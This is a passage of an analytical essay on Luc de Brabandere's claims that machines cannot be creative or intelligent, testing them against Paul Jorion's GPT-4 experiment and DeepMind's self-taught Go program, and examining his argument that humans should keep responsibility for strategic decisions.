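De Brabandere was a sceptic about AI well before this book. In Worldcrunch's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Simply Impossible*, an undated opinion piece, he tells of schoolchildren who had to complete the sentence "The cat has … legs and the bird …". All but one filled in four and two. The other child wrote that the cat had pain in his legs and the bird was sad about it. De Brabandere argues that intelligence comes in many kinds, and that programmers can reproduce almost none of them. In his view, a computer can recognise a face but not find it beautiful, and it "can compare ideas, but it cannot have an idea".

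Some of these claims are about feelings and others about abilities, and the two kinds need different evidence. He also wrote that the very essence of intelligence is that it is human. If he meant this as a definition, no machine could count as intelligent whatever it did, and the definition would not help predict what machines will do.

The claim about ideas is more open to challenge. In *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent than we* (2024), an interviewer for the Belgian newspaper L'Écho told Paul Jorion, an anthropologist who had co-founded an AI company, that de Brabandere believed a machine would never come up with a good title for a novel. Jorion replied that this had been true until GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He had explained to the machine how the poet Jacques Prévert worked, and he thought its third attempt was better than Prévert. Jorion's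 opinion of a poem he had coached the machine to write is weak evidence, but de Brabandere has since moved towards Jorion's view. In the IMD talk of March 2026, he said that a novelist could usefully ask ChatGPT for titles and might get some that he would never have considered, but that a human still had to make the final choice.

In that talk, de Brabandere described two limits of AI. According to Haanaes and de Brabandere, the first is creativity, because a machine "cannot escape its own programming". It can combine patterns into new options, but it cannot drop its starting assumptions and jump to something else. This is the article's paraphrase, though he also said in his own words that "you will never imitate thinking with an algorithm".

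Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of this. As Jorion pointed out in L'Écho, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions after studying games that people had played. In 2017, DeepMind presented a successor that started with only the rules, improved by playing against itself, and then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

Those 100 games refute the claim that "a machine cannot escape its own programming" if it means that a machine cannot find a good idea that nobody gave it. The programmers supplied the rules and a method of learning, but they could not have written in the winning strategy, because no human player knew it. If the claim means only that a computer carries out its instructions, it is true but puts very little limit on what a computer can do. Each step inside a language model is arithmetic, as in a pascaline, but its developers do not write its answers. They train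 it by adjusting billions of numbers, and cannot tell from those numbers in advance what it will find.

In Worldcrunch, de Brabandere complained that the media revive a "myth" about AI whenever a computer wins a game. He defines creativity as a change in how people look at things, so he could reply that playing Go well is not creative. This is a reconstruction from his definitions, not an answer he gave in the IMD talk. People invented the game, set its rules and decided what counts as winning, and the program stayed within that frame. He might call the program's strategies inventions, as he did the calculating machines, because there is a form of necessity in them. He could add that the score in a game of Go settles who played better, while nobody can prove that a novel has the right title.

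The first half of this reply can be tested, at least roughly. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before a major change of outlook in a science and see whether it proposes the change. Or they could give people and models the same unpublished business problems, and ask judges who do not know the source which answers redefine the business and which only improve it. De Brabandere would have to say in advance what counts as a new frame. If he decided afterwards that whatever a machine had done was still inside the old frame, no evidence could count against the claim, as with the definition of intelligence in Worldcrunch.

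The second half gives his argument less support. He says that the "last mile" of choosing a title means giving up rationality, but a machine, or even a pair of dice, can easily pick one title from a list without proof that it is best. Nobody takes responsibility for a choice made by dice, but he treats responsibility as a separate limit.

### What people should not delegate

In the IMD talk, de Brabandere said, "I don't want to assign a machine some responsibilities". Unlike the first limit, this one concerns what people should hand over to machines, so no benchmark can refute it. His example is a chief executive who commits to a strategy that nobody can guarantee. In his view, the idea becomes good when a human being decides on it and accepts the risk.

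That last step makes more sense as a point about accountability than as a literal claim, because a brave person's approval does not improve a bad strategy. Employees and shareholders can question a chief executive, and a board can dismiss one. They cannot hold a program to account in this way, so if a company lets software choose its strategy, everyone can blame the software.

But if a machine makes better decisions than a person, people who insist on deciding for themselves will sometimes do harm. And a tired manager who approves whatever the machine suggests is responsible in name only. De Brabandere says "some responsibilities", so he presumably accepts delegating others, but apart from strategy he does not say which ones people must keep. He also blurs his own distinction by adding that no algorithm can replicate the executive's judgement, which is another claim about ability. The case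 for keeping a human in charge would be stronger without that claim, because it would still hold if a machine had excellent judgement.

De Brabandere warns against letting machines think for us, and he regards AI as "a reason to think more". He advises spending less time forecasting the future and more time preparing for it. He does not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) in the IMD article or the Worldcrunch piece.
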